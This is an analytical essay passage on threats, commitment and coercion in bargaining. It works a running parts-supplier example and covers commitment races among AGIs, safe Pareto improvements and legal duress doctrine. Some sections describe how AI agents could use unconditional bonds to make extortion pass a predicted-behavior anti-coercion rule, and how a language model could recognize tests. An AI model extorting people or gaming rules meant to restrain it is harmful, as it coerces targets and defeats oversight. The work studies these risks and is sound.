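A's income depends on q, the chance that it will buy the parts after a refusal. The predicted-behavior test depends on p, the chance that it will buy them if it never makes a demand. A can raise q without raising p by depositing 6 with an outsider and agreeing to lose the money only if B refuses a demand and A then fails to buy. If A instead agreed to lose the money in any month in which it doesn't buy, whether or not it has asked B for anything, the bond would raise p as well.

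| | Chance of harm after a refusal (q) | Chance of harm with no demand (p) | B pays | A keeps | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Threat |
| Bond lost only after a refusal | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 | Threat |
| Bond lost in any month without a purchase | 1 | 1 | 33 | 27 | Offer |

Both bonds give A leverage, because either one makes buying cheaper than backing down once B has refused. Only the unconditional bond also changes how the test classifies the demand, because it gives A a reason to buy even if A has never contacted B. That bond both makes B willing to pay and lowers the baseline, so that the demand for payment counts as an offer.

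The unconditional bond earns A slightly less because A forfeits it when B pays. That reduces their shared total from 100 to 94. Under Nash's solution they split the loss equally, so B pays 33 and A keeps 27 after losing the 6. Without a rule against coercion, A would choose the conditional bond and earn 30. Under the predicted-behavior test, A would switch to the unconditional bond if being caught making a threat cost it more than 3 a month on average. B would then be 3 a month worse off than without the rule.

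### A reputation for stubbornness

A can also gain leverage without a contract or a bond if B suspects that A might never give in. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two parties dividing a fixed sum. Each party has a small chance of being irrational, in which case it always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less. Otherwise, it is rational but can pretend to be stubborn. Each side makes a demand, and if the demands are incompatible, they wait for one side to concede. Both lose by waiting, because each prefers money now to money later.

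A rational party concedes at random times, at a rate that leaves its opponent just willing to keep waiting. If A demands a share a and B demands a share b, and B discounts the future at rate r, A's rate of concession is

$$\lambda_A = \frac{r(1 - a)}{a + b - 1}$$

B's rate has the same form, with the roles reversed. Only rational parties concede, so the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be truly stubborn. In equilibrium, the two sides must become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn. If one side's reputation for stubbornness would grow too slowly, that side must compensate by conceding at the very start with some probability.

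In the model, suppose A demands 30 a month, which gives it half of the 70 that the two gain by agreeing, while B offers only 23, which keeps 60 percent of the gain for B. Both are equally patient, and each has a one in a hundred chance of being stubborn. A then concedes at rate 5r and B at rate 4r. A builds its reputation faster, and B gives in immediately with a probability of about 60 percent. If the chance of stubbornness is only one in ten thousand, that probability rises to 84 percent. A has the advantage because it asks for a smaller share. B gains more by conceding to a smaller demand, so a rational A has to concede more quickly to keep B waiting. If A holds out, B therefore becomes convinced sooner that A is stubborn.

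Patience also helps. Abreu and Gul found that the parties divide the surplus in inverse proportion to their discount rates when many kinds of stubbornness are possible and the chance of irrationality approaches zero. If B's discount rate were twice A's, A would get two thirds of the surplus, or about 41.7 a month. A workshop with wages to pay could easily be less patient than a software agent with few running costs.

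Abreu and Pearce extended the model to parties that can affect each other's income while they bargain. They found that a party can secure almost all of its payoff from Nash's threat game by demanding the share that Nash's theory gives it, accepting nothing less, and carrying out the threat until the other side gives in. For A, this means asking for 30 and buying up the parts in every month that B refuses.

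*'Take it or Leave it' Offers* applies the same idea to threats to walk away from a negotiation. A rational negotiator can make such a threat credible by imitating an obstinate one. The article finds that the option shifts bargaining power toward the party that can influence the deadline.

This kind of reputation gives A leverage long before it changes the label. Suppose a truly stubborn A would buy the parts every month B doesn't pay, even if it had never asked for money, while a rational A buys them only because it expects B to give in. If the forecaster sees a 1% chance that A is stubborn, p is 0.01 and B's baseline is 99.35. The demand is clearly a threat, although B may well pay at once.

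If B holds out, the forecast changes as rational As who were imitating stubborn ones give up. When both parties discount the future at 1 percent a month, the chance that an A still buying is truly stubborn reaches 10 percent only after 46 months and 100 percent after 92, at which point the demand counts as an offer. Few workshops could hold out that long, so a contract or a bond is a much faster way to make the demand count as an offer.

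Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model, with obstinate bargainers built into the game. Subjects imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts. The results support the claim that people use stubbornness as a bargaining posture, but the experiments didn't test whether people would commit to harm to change how a rule classified their demands.

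### What may differ for AI agents

Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. If both sides in that culture know each other's limits, the first firm offer ends the bargaining, because the other side can only accept or refuse it. He thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to make such commitments. Software agents may come closer to having one.

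A's operator could publish the agent's code and let B run a copy to see what the agent does after a refusal. A program could hold A's bond and send it to charity if the month ended without a purchase. B could not bribe the program to waive the forfeit, though it might be able to bribe a supplier to do so.

These methods have limits. B needs to know that the published code is the code A is running, and that the operator will not save 5 by replacing it after a refusal. If the operator can replace it at will, the agent's firmness proves little. If A is a language model, reading its code won't tell B how it will behave, and a test may mislead B if A can recognize tests. The program holding the bond also needs someone to report whether A bought the parts, and B can try to bribe that person.

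If A opens its code to convince B that it will buy the parts, a rule-maker can also read the instruction to stop when B pays. A could leave that instruction out by using the unconditional bond and accepting the loss of 3 a month.

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether language-model agents use this manoeuvre. A suitable experiment could give agents the payoffs of the parts example and let them choose between the two bonds before they contact B. Some agents would bargain under a predicted-behavior test with a fine for threats, and others under no rule. Agents in both groups might choose a bond for leverage, but if those facing the test chose the unconditional bond more often than the others, even though it earns 27 instead of 30, that would be evidence that they were accepting a lower payoff to change the label.

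## What happens when targets and rivals also commit?

An agent gains nothing by committing to harm a target that has bound itself never to pay. Suppose workshop B leaves a deposit with an outsider and loses it if B ever pays anyone to keep the parts on the market. If A hears about the deposit before committing, it can work out that buying the parts would cost 5 a month and never bring in a payment. A therefore leaves B alone, and B keeps its 100.

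The deposit protects B only if A hears about it in time. Three orders of play are possible:

| Who commits, and what they know | What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| B commits first, and A knows | A does not commit | 0 | 100 |
| A commits first, and B knows | B pays 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Both commit, each in ignorance of the other | A buys up the parts and B refuses to pay | −5 | 35 |

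In the last case, A and B together get 30 a month instead of 100. Each would have held back if it had known about the other, but they find out only after it is too late to hold back.

B needs a much larger deposit than A does. A's deposit only had to exceed 5, the cost of buying the parts. Once A has committed, B gets 70 by paying and 35 by refusing, so B needs a deposit of more than 35 to make refusing the better choice at that price. But A can lower its price. With a deposit of 36, B would rather pay A 28 and lose the deposit, which leaves it with 36, than refuse and get 35. B's deposit must be at least 65 to rule out every payment.

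B also takes a risk by binding itself, because A may already have committed. In that case, refusing costs B 35 a month. If A hasn't committed yet but is about to, refusing saves B 30. Let r be the probability that A has already committed. B gains by binding itself if 30(1 − r) is greater than 35r, that is, if r is below about 46 percent. The longer B waits, the higher r is likely to be, so B has a reason to bind itself before it knows much about A.

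### One target in seven

A faces a similar gamble when it commits before it knows which targets will pay. Let s be the share of targets that pay 30. The others refuse, and A loses 5 a month on each of them. A's average income per target is

$$30s - 5(1 - s) = 35s - 5$$

This is positive whenever s is greater than 1/7, so A gains by committing if more than one target in seven will pay. If A's purchasing rule covers twenty workshops, three payers are enough. The three pay 90 in total, and A spends 85 buying up the parts that the other seventeen need, so A earns 5 a month. The workshops together lose 1,195 a month.

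For other harms, suppose that the act costs A an amount c and the target an amount h, and that those who pay split the gains equally with A, as in Nash's solution. The share of payers that A needs is then

$$\frac{2c}{h + c}$$

If the harm is cheap to carry out, A needs very few targets to pay. If buying up the parts cost A only 0.5, one payer in every sixty-five targets would be enough. A's choice of bond matters less. With the unconditional bond of 6, which makes the demand count as an offer, A keeps 27 from each payer instead of 30, and the share of targets who must pay rises from 14 percent to about 16 percent.

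All this assumes that A can't tell in advance who will refuse. If A can tell and can exclude refusers, a refusal policy protects the workshop that adopts it. Under a rule that covers everyone, B's refusal mainly helps other workshops, by lowering the share of payers toward the point at which A gives up. B gets 35 by refusing and would get 70 by paying. Eighteen of the twenty workshops would have to refuse before A's rule lost money, and each would do better by letting the others refuse.

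A can also decide to ignore refusal policies and buy up the parts even when a target has committed to refusing. This costs A 5 a month for every target that really has committed. A comes out ahead if more than one in seven of the workshops that would have refused see that refusing won't protect them and pay instead. The workshops could respond by committing to refuse even agents that ignore refusals, and A could commit to ignoring that as well. Each new commitment works only on a party that hears about it before settling its own policy, so the outcome still depends on who learns what, and when.

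### The race to commit

In a commitment race, each party gains by committing itself before it learns what the others have committed to. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can get caught in such races, sometimes with disastrous results. He had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems with broad abilities at or above human level, which might be able to rewrite their own code.

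Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. Because they look only at the options in front of them and not at how those options came about, they also give in to credible threats, unless they care enough about their reputation. Each therefore wants to make the commitment that the others have to take as given.

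Each agent in this race learns about the others while it is making its own choices, and it yields to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. Who moves first therefore depends on what the agents know, not on clock time. If A signs its contract on March 1 and B binds itself on April 1 without having heard of the contract, A still ends up with −5 despite committing earlier. If B instead studies A's code in February and predicts the March contract, B may decide to pay before A has signed anything, which makes B the second mover even though it chose earlier. An agent that is good at predicting others may therefore be at a disadvantage, and might prefer not to study them.

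In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AGIs each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet, and their policies lock them into a war.

The two formulas can give nearly the same payment. In the parts example, with A committed to buying and money moving only from B to A, Nash's formula sets the payment at 30 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula sets it at about 31.3. If A insists on at least 31.3 and B refuses to pay more than 30, together they lose 70 a month over a difference of 1.3. They could also agree on Nash's formula and still clash, if A applies it to a world in which it is already committed to buying, while B applies it to the world before A came along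 and concludes that it owes nothing. A rule against coercion is supposed to settle this same dispute over baselines.

Agents that threaten the same target can also make incompatible commitments. Suppose agent C can buy up a second part that B needs, at a cost of 5, and B gets 35 whether it loses one part or both. B has only 65 to lose, so A and C can't collect more than 65 between them. If A locks in a demand for 30 and C hears of it, C can ask for up to 35. If each locks in a demand for 40 without knowing about the other, B would keep only 20 after paying both, so it refuses both. A and C each lose 5, and B gets 35.

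DiGiovanni gives a similar example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case risks from AI. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in 60 percent during that delay.

Kokotajlo answers the objection that no intelligent agent would make such a stupid commitment. He replies that agents have a motive to commit early, when they know less, so they may not be very wise when they do it. They would all gain if everyone took longer to think, but each gains by committing sooner.

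Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo thinks that AGIs may be different because they could bind themselves by changing their code and prove to others that they had. Some would also be hard to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less. Besides, people do fight, especially where no authority can stop them. Another suggestion is that an AGI foolish enough to fall for this argument would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. He says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big.

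His case is strongest where parties can commit faster than they can learn about each other. A workshop and a purchasing agent that exchange monthly letters could often learn of each other's commitments before making their own, but two software agents that can each sign thousands of contracts an hour might not.

### How the predicted-behavior test affects the race

The predicted-behavior test has the same weakness as Kokotajlo's cowards, because it ignores how A's commitment came about. An agent that commits early therefore gains leverage over its target, and if the commitment is unconditional, the test also permits its demand. When A's and B's commitments collide, the test finds no threat. It counts A's letter as an offer, because A was going to buy the parts anyway, and B as having turned that offer down. Together they have lost 70 a month, though neither has broken the rule.

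Changing the definition may not help. Under the definition in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a threat is extortion only if carrying it out would leave the extorter worse off than the default. A's unconditional bond of 6 makes the default worse for A than carrying out the threat, since A loses 6 by leaving the parts alone and 5 by buying them. A therefore no longer meets that condition.

The test can also make collisions more likely. Without a rule against coercion, A would choose the conditional bond, which binds it only after a refusal. If A learned that B had bound itself never to pay, A could choose not to make the demand, and the result would be 0 for A and 100 for B. To pass the test, A needs the unconditional bond instead, which binds it even if it never writes to B. When A discovers that B will never pay, it still has to buy the parts or lose the 6. It buys them, and the result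 is −5 for A and 35 for B.

B also has more reason to hurry. If A's demand were a threat, B could complain to whoever enforces the rule. Once A has made harming B the default, B can't do that, and its only remaining protection is its own refusal policy, which has to be in place before A commits.

Targets can use the same loophole to retaliate. B might commit to an act that costs A 10 in any month in which A buys up the parts, and only afterwards ask A to stop. If A refuses, A is no worse off than forecast, because B was going to retaliate anyway. The test therefore clears B, which many people would welcome, but it does so for the same reason that it clears A. A rule-maker could use a forecast from an earlier date, though agents might race to commit before that date.

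### Refusing some of the time, and refusing in public

B can make a collision less damaging by refusing most of the time instead of always. If B pays 30 with a probability of one in eight, A loses 0.625 a month on average by committing, so A has no reason to commit. If A commits anyway, B still has some chance of getting 70. B can accept smaller demands more often, because a demand for 10 is profitable for A only if B pays more than one time in three.

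A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the version of the agenda on the forum LessWrong, argued that smart agents would solve the whole problem with a policy for giving in to threats without encouraging them. DiGiovanni replied that such a policy deters only those who know about it. The other party may have committed because it expected a different policy. In the parts example, A might have signed in March assuming that two workshops in seven pay every time. B's carefully chosen one-in-eight policy would then come too late to affect A's decision.

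A's incentive to carry out a threat also depends on whether other targets are watching. If B is the only target and has credibly bound itself to refuse, A gains nothing by harming it. But if A has nineteen other targets, it could lose their payments by sparing B. A may even want one target to resist, because seeing the harm keeps the others paying.

The advantage shifts to the target when one target faces many possible extorters. If paying A would attract two more agents with similar demands, giving in would cost B 90 a month. Refusing A costs B 65, so refusing is cheaper if it deters the others. Governments that won't negotiate with terrorists are often in this position. An extorter with no other targets also has no one else to intimidate by punishing a refusal.

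In ordinary trade, by contrast, a supplier known for wrecking deals when it doesn't get its price loses customers. A's targets can't go elsewhere, because A can buy up their parts whether or not they want to do business with it. An audience therefore makes an extorter more stubborn, although it would discipline a greedy seller.

This helps predict who will hold out, but it doesn't prevent conflict. When there are many extorters and many targets, both sides have reputations to protect, so an extorter may attack or a target may resist for reasons that have little to do with the other party. With only two parties, as in the Cold War, there is no audience to give one side more reason than the other to hold out.

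### A compulsory delay

A protocol called Boomerang would give the parties time to notice a collision before it happens. The name comes from a version of the game of chicken in which a steering wheel that a driver throws away comes back after a fixed time, and he has one last chance to catch it.

Suppose the delay is thirty days. A registers its commitment to buy the parts on March 1, and B registers its refusal policy on March 10, before it has heard about A. A's commitment becomes final on March 31 and B's on April 9. Each can withdraw until then. Each submits its final decision beforehand in scrambled form, so that nobody can read it but everybody can later check that it hasn't changed. Only the party with the later date may make its decision depend on the other's. B can therefore submit "if A keeps its commitment, I withdraw mine". A keeps its commitment, B withdraws and pays, and they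 get 30 and 70 instead of −5 and 35.

The secrecy is necessary because if A could prove on March 2 that it would never withdraw, its commitment would in effect be final at once, and the parties would race to give such proofs. The protocol lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. Another rule lets the earlier party agree to wait for a better proposal from the later one, so the two can improve on whatever they registered in haste.

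Under the protocol, agents still have to race to register first. If B had registered on March 1 and A on March 10, A would have withdrawn instead, and B would have kept its 100. An agent that plans to live by extortion will register early, while a workshop may not think to register until the first demand arrives. The protocol saves B from the worst outcome but does not stop A from taking 30 a month. After March 31, the forecast includes A's commitment like any other, so A's demand would still count as an offer under the predicted-behavior test.

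Enforcement is a larger problem. The parties need a shared register, such as a blockchain or an international body, and committing anywhere else must be harder. A could get around the protocol by leaving its bond with a private outsider who has never heard of it. A could also announce its decision in public and pay an intermediary to submit it, so that only the intermediary can prove the announcement true. Or it could build a reputation for never withdrawing, even when it registers second.

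### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, argues that agents don't have to rush to commit. ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. According to the post, an agent that hasn't yet looked at the other side's commitment can't be influenced by it, so it can take its time, decide on a fair demand and bind itself before looking. When both sides do this, neither gains an advantage by committing early.

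The two demands may still overlap, so the post adds a graduated penalty. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each has committed to taking 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus a further half a percent for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. The process settles with each holding 47 percent. They lose 6 percent of the pie because their demands overlapped by 2 percent, which is much better than losing all of it.

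A could use a graduated penalty too. If A wants 31 and B will pay only 30, A could buy one of the month's ten lots instead of all ten. But this keeps losses small only if the two demands are already close. Two strangers dividing a pie may both think of half, but here A thinks it should get 30 and B thinks A should get nothing, with no obvious point in between that both would choose without knowing the other's choice.

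The post's author had doubts within days. On April 13 he gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working, because an agent may find it hard to think about its own commitment without accidentally imagining the other side's. On April 16 he reported a potentially fatal flaw. Some opponents behave like a rock with an ultimatum attached. They can't negotiate, so an agent can only accept or refuse. The agent could make an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that became a "rock" before that opponent could have known about the exception. In the parts example, B would pay A if A had bound itself without knowing that B would pay. This gives B 70 instead of 35 whenever it meets such an opponent, and it seems to attract no new ones. But if every target reasons this way, opponents benefit from becoming rocks after all, and the race starts again.

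A commenter on the post replied that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If agents learn that many rocks are former bargainers who hid their origins, they will suspect and refuse all rocks, and the trick will stop working. The post's author thought this might be a better account than his own but was less sure than before that races end fairly. The reply also depends on targets asking where a commitment came from, which the predicted-behavior test does not require.

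### Deciding without updating

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its starting beliefs and then follows it whatever it later learns. Suppose B starts out believing that agents like A commit only if they predict B will pay. Given that belief, its best policy is to refuse every demand. B then refuses even when it can see that A has already committed and that paying would leave it 35 better off. B needs no deposit as long as A can verify how B makes decisions.

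Being updateless prevents some crude mistakes, since the agent can plan in advance for many different opponents. But as Kokotajlo points out, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Agents have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible, so it is itself part of the race to commit first. He says he once resolved to be updateless and is now glad he couldn't make the resolution binding.

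How well the policy works also depends on the beliefs it starts from. If A initially believes that one workshop in five will pay, it expects to earn 2 a month per target and commits. If B initially believes that A would never commit against a refuser, B refuses. Each is following the best policy given its beliefs, but A gets −5, B gets 35, and neither will reconsider when it sees what is happening.

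In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that updatelessness, or any kind of conditional commitment, can stop agents from overlooking obvious contingencies but doesn't remove their incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. A could avoid every collision by committing to buy the parts unless the target has already bound itself to refuse. Once the workshops heard about this exception, they would all bind themselves, and A would earn nothing. So A has a reason to leave the exception out, even though that makes a collision possible.

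### Making a failed bargain less harmful

Safe Pareto improvements leave the parties' demands unchanged and are meant to reduce the damage when those demands turn out to be incompatible. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In DiGiovanni's agenda, a change in how agents bargain is "safe" if it makes all of them better off regardless of the strategies they started with, so the parties don't need to agree on what is fair.

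Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In one example, two players send representatives to settle a dispute. Each representative can press or drop a demand, with or without an army. If both press with armies, each player loses 3. If both press without armies, each gains 1. The players tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash without armies as if it were as bad as a clash with them. The representatives then bargain as they would have before, but if they clash, each player gains 1 instead of losing 3. The players don't have to estimate how likely a clash is.

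A surrogate goal does something similar for one party. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term the following year. Suppose B's operator changes its agent so that it minds some harmless event slightly more than losing the parts. The event might be A deleting one of A's own files, which is worth 5 to A. A will now prefer to threaten to delete the file, because B's agent is a little more likely to pay. If B refuses, A deletes the file and loses 5, the same amount it would have lost by buying the parts, but B's operator still gets 100 instead of 35.

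The harmless event has to cost A about as much as the real harm. If it cost A nothing, A could threaten everybody without needing one target in seven to pay. The surrogate goal may also remove whatever protection the rule against coercion gave B. B loses no money when A deletes the file, so a predicted-behavior test that measures B's position in money would count the demand as an offer even if A had committed to nothing in advance.

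More generally, these methods preserve the parties' bargaining power. DiGiovanni counts this as an advantage, because higher demands would make conflict more likely and lower demands would make a party easier to exploit. B is therefore less likely to be harmed, but if it would have paid A 30 before, it still pays 30.

The parties might not agree to such an improvement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied agents that can read each other's programs and choose based on what they find. They gave conditions under which each agent prefers to take part and ends up no worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demand. In the parts example, B would get 70 by giving in, and A would get 0 by giving in to B's refusal. One fallback that meets this standard is for A to leave the parts alone while B gives 30 to charity. A then gets 0 and B gets 70,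 compared with −5 and 35 if A buys up the parts.

The conditions matter because if A could count on this same fallback, it would lose nothing from a failed demand, so it would make demands of everyone. B could also safely commit to refusing, since it would get 70 either way. Both would then commit every time, and charity would get 30 a month that B could have kept if A had never been involved. DiGiovanni's agenda treats this as a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else covers the losses. As a safeguard, he proposes that a party join only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been had that party stayed out.

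The agenda lists two other difficulties. A party that refuses to join may bargain harder against those who do, and the parties may insist on different improvements, which makes choosing one a new bargaining problem. The 2024 results also assume that the agents commit independently and can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. Unpublished work suggests that independence may not be essential, but DiGiovanni says that this needs checking. In a race, where one party's early commitment is meant to influence the other's, independence is the assumption most likely to fail.

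Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so a hasty commitment could prevent an agent from using them. In the example of B's operator, a refusal policy signed in January might have that effect on B permanently.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) examined safe Pareto improvements that rest on commitments others can verify only after the fact. In some cases they found efficient ways to tell whether such an improvement exists, but they proved that the problem is computationally hard in others. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported a first, brief evaluation of whether current AI models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, and said a staff shortage was holding the research back.

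## Can the test ask what the agent would do if no threat were possible?

A rule-maker can catch most advance commitments by forecasting what the agent would have done if it could never have gained by threatening. Agent A would then have had no reason to bind itself to buy the parts. It would have left workshop B alone, and B would have had its 100, which is the no-threat baseline. B gets only 35 if it refuses A's demand, so the demand is a threat whether or not A committed itself first.

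Elhauge developed this idea as a test for courts. He calls a threat contrived if the threatened act would not have occurred had no threat been possible. He argues that courts should not uphold an agreement won by such a threat, even if the threatened act is lawful. If the act would have occurred anyway, he calls the statement an uncontrived warning. The wording doesn't affect the classification, and in principle the speaker's purpose doesn't either, although a person with no reason to do the harm apart from the threat probably wouldn't have done it if no threat had been possible.

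Elhauge applies the test to *Austin Instrument v. Loral*, a leading American case from 1971. Austin supplied gear parts that Loral needed for Navy radar sets. When Loral won a second Navy contract, it told Austin it would order only the parts on which Austin was the lowest bidder. Austin objected, and the next day it threatened to stop deliveries under the first contract unless Loral ordered all the parts from it and paid more, even for parts already delivered. Austin blamed rising costs. Elhauge finds this implausible, because a company that loses money on gear parts would not insist on supplying more of them, and future costs can't explain a higher price for past deliveries. Austin would probably have kept delivering if it couldn't have made the threat, so the threat was contrived.

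### Before the threat, after it, or without it

Other writers have put the forecast at a different point. Schelling's definition of a warning looks at the moment just before the speaker makes the threat. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, look at the moment just after the victim refuses, because they want to know whether the threat is credible. The forecasts for A differ as follows:

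| A's situation | Just before the demand | Just after a refusal | If A could never gain by threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | Leaves B alone | Leaves B alone | Leaves B alone |
| Bond lost only after a refusal | Leaves B alone | Buys the parts | Leaves B alone |
| Bond lost in any month without a purchase | Buys the parts | Buys the parts | Leaves B alone |
| A's own plant uses the part | Buys the parts | Buys the parts | Buys the parts |

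Only the no-threat baseline separates the company with a plant from all the others. Under Schelling's definition, A's letter is a warning once the unconditional bond is in place. Elhauge objects that A prefers buying the parts only because it arranged to have that preference. The predicted-behavior test uses a forecast from the same moment as Schelling's definition, so it has the same gap. Schelling had less reason to worry about the gap because he was studying which threats work and drew no conclusions about which to forbid.

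Some philosophers use what the victim expected before hearing the threat as the baseline. Elhauge points out that nearly everyone who hears that a supplier is about to break a contract had expected the supplier to keep it, so every such message would count as a threat under this baseline, including warnings that the customer is glad to have. Suppose A opens a plant in March that needs the whole stock of the part. B hasn't heard about the plant and expects its usual 100. A letter from A offering to leave the parts on the market for 30 would count as a threat, although B would be worse off without it.

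The prediction of what the agent would do without a threat can also be a probability. In *Wolf v. Marlton*, a divorcing couple wanted to get out of a contract to buy a house in a new development. They threatened to complete the purchase and resell to a buyer chosen for being undesirable, which would lower the value of the builder's other lots. They might have sold to such a person anyway by taking the highest bid. But the threat raised that chance to certainty, and Elhauge treats any threat that overstates the odds as contrived. If they had truthfully told the builder that there was an even chance of such a sale, that statement would have been a warning.

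A could be in the same position if its plant had an even chance of needing the parts next month. B's baseline would be 67.5. A could truthfully describe the odds and offer to stay away in exchange for 20, which would leave B with 80. If A instead wrote that it would certainly buy the parts unless B paid, refusing would leave B with 35, or 32.5 below its baseline.

### The argument from preferences

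Elhauge's proof compares how each party ranks payment, peace and harm. B ranks peace (100) above payment (70), and payment above harm (35). Anyone who gives in to a threat must have this ranking. If B preferred harm to payment, it would refuse, and if it preferred payment to peace, A could get the money just by asking.

When A has no plant, it prefers payment (30) to peace (0), and peace to harm (−5). If a rule stops A from making the demand, A leaves B alone and B keeps the 30, so the threat is contrived and forbidding it protects B.

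Now suppose A has a plant, and buying up the parts is worth 15 a month to it after all costs. A ranks payment (30) above harm (15), and harm above peace (0). If a rule stops A from writing to B to demand payment, A buys the parts. Both are then worse off than if B had paid, because A gets 15 instead of 30 and B gets 35 instead of 70.

Elhauge adds that nobody needs a contrived threat to reach a deal that raises the parties' combined wealth. Suppose A wants B to move its deliveries to the early morning, which would save A 25 a month and cost B 10. A can get this by offering B 15. If the change saved A only 10 and cost B 25, B would turn down any price that A was willing to pay. A threat might still force B to agree, but together they would be 15 worse off. If B resists, A either carries out the threat, at a joint cost of 70, or backs down after wasting both parties' time.

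He concludes that both parties to a contract would agree beforehand to ban contrived threats. A customer who expects the supplier to threaten her later will insist on better terms and invest less in the relationship, which hurts the supplier too. This reasoning doesn't apply to strangers. A ban costs A 30 a month and gives it nothing in return, unless A is also likely to become a target. The demand only moves money from B to A, so their total is 100 either way. The case for the ban between A and B therefore rests on protecting B and avoiding the fights that break out when targets refuse.

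Advance commitment complicates the proof because it changes A's ranking. With the unconditional bond of 6, A keeps 27 if B pays 33, loses 5 if it buys the parts and loses 6 if it leaves B alone. A now ranks harming B above leaving it alone, just as a company with a plant does. Elhauge therefore also asks whether A would have made the commitment if it could never have made a demand. A would not have, because the bond would have cost it at least 5 a month and earned nothing. This makes both the commitment and any threat that depends on it contrived.

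The same reasoning applies to the empty warehouse, since renting it makes no sense unless B pays. It doesn't apply to A's side contract with B's competitor, which earns A 3 a month even if A never writes to B, so A might well have signed it in a world without threats. An agent trying to get around the no-threat baseline would therefore look for a way of harming B that earns at least a small profit on its own, and then charge B much more than that profit to stop.

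### The case for enforcing the deal

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that courts should uphold any agreement made under a credible threat, however coercive, because the victim suffers the threatened harm if courts refuse.

Their model is a sale. Suppose a seller has agreed to deliver a machine for 100. It is worth 160 to the buyer, but the seller's costs have unexpectedly risen to 130, so he loses 30 by delivering. If he breaks the contract, he expects to pay 20 in damages, which go to the buyer. His threat to walk away is credible because walking away is cheaper. The buyer would gain 60 from delivery at the old price but gets only 20 in damages. Let *p* be the old price, *C* the seller's new cost, *v* the machine's value to the buyer, and *D<sub>S</sub>* and *D<sub>B</sub>* what damages cost the seller and bring the buyer. A price increase Δ makes both better off than a broken contract if

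$$C - p - D_S \;<\; \Delta \;<\; v - p - D_B$$

Here that means any increase between 10 and 40. At 25, the buyer gains 35 and the seller loses 5. But if the buyer can recover the 25 in court after delivery, the seller will expect her to do so. He will break the contract instead, and she will end up with 20. She needs to be able to commit to paying, and a court that voids the increase prevents that.

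Courts usually ask whether the victim had a reasonable alternative to agreeing. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think this question is useless, since a victim with a good alternative would have refused the deal. A court that voids the agreement because she had no reasonable alternative leaves her with the poor alternative she was trying to avoid.

Their rule also helps a buyer who can't tell whether the seller is bluffing. She can agree to the increase and let a court return the money if the seller would have delivered anyway. A seller whose costs haven't risen therefore has nothing to gain by pretending they have. Judges do little damage if they sometimes overlook a genuine cost increase. If they do so one time in five, sellers will ask for an increase that is 25 percent larger, and buyers will accept because they have some chance of getting it back. Mistaking a bluff for a genuine cost increase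 is worse, because it makes bluffing profitable, but Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar still prefer their rule to the alternatives.

B is in much the same position as the buyer in April. A has put up its unconditional bond and will buy the parts unless B pays. If the payment is final, B pays 33 and keeps 67. If a rule meant to protect B lets it reclaim the money, A won't make a deal, and B gets 35, which is 32 a month less.

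### Incentives and circularity

Elhauge replies that enforcement encourages people to make such threats. In March, A is still deciding whether to put up the bond. If it knows that B can reclaim any payment, the bond is a waste of money, and B keeps its 100. Some agents might commit anyway, because they don't know the rule or hope to escape it. Let k be their share. Under a rule that voids payments, B gets 100 − 65k on average. If payments are final and every agent commits, B gets 67. Voiding payments is then better for B as long as k is below 33/65, or about half.

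In *Credible Coercion*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar grant that relief can help victims if it deters people from making threats. Part of the disagreement is about what a rule can deter. No court can stop the price of steel from rising, so if it voids the seller's price increase, the seller will just break the contract. But a rule could deter A's bond, because A chooses it with the rule in mind.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also make an exception for parties that manipulate the credibility of their own threats by running up costs or debts. Competition makes this more tempting because it keeps prices low, so a small increase in costs can leave the seller with a loss. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call such efforts socially wasteful and would let courts refuse to uphold the deal if they can verify the manipulation. The parties can also protect themselves with a contract that pays the seller's costs plus a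 margin. A seller who merely neglects to prevent trouble, for example by not lining up a second supplier, is harder to catch, though the seller also loses by such neglect.

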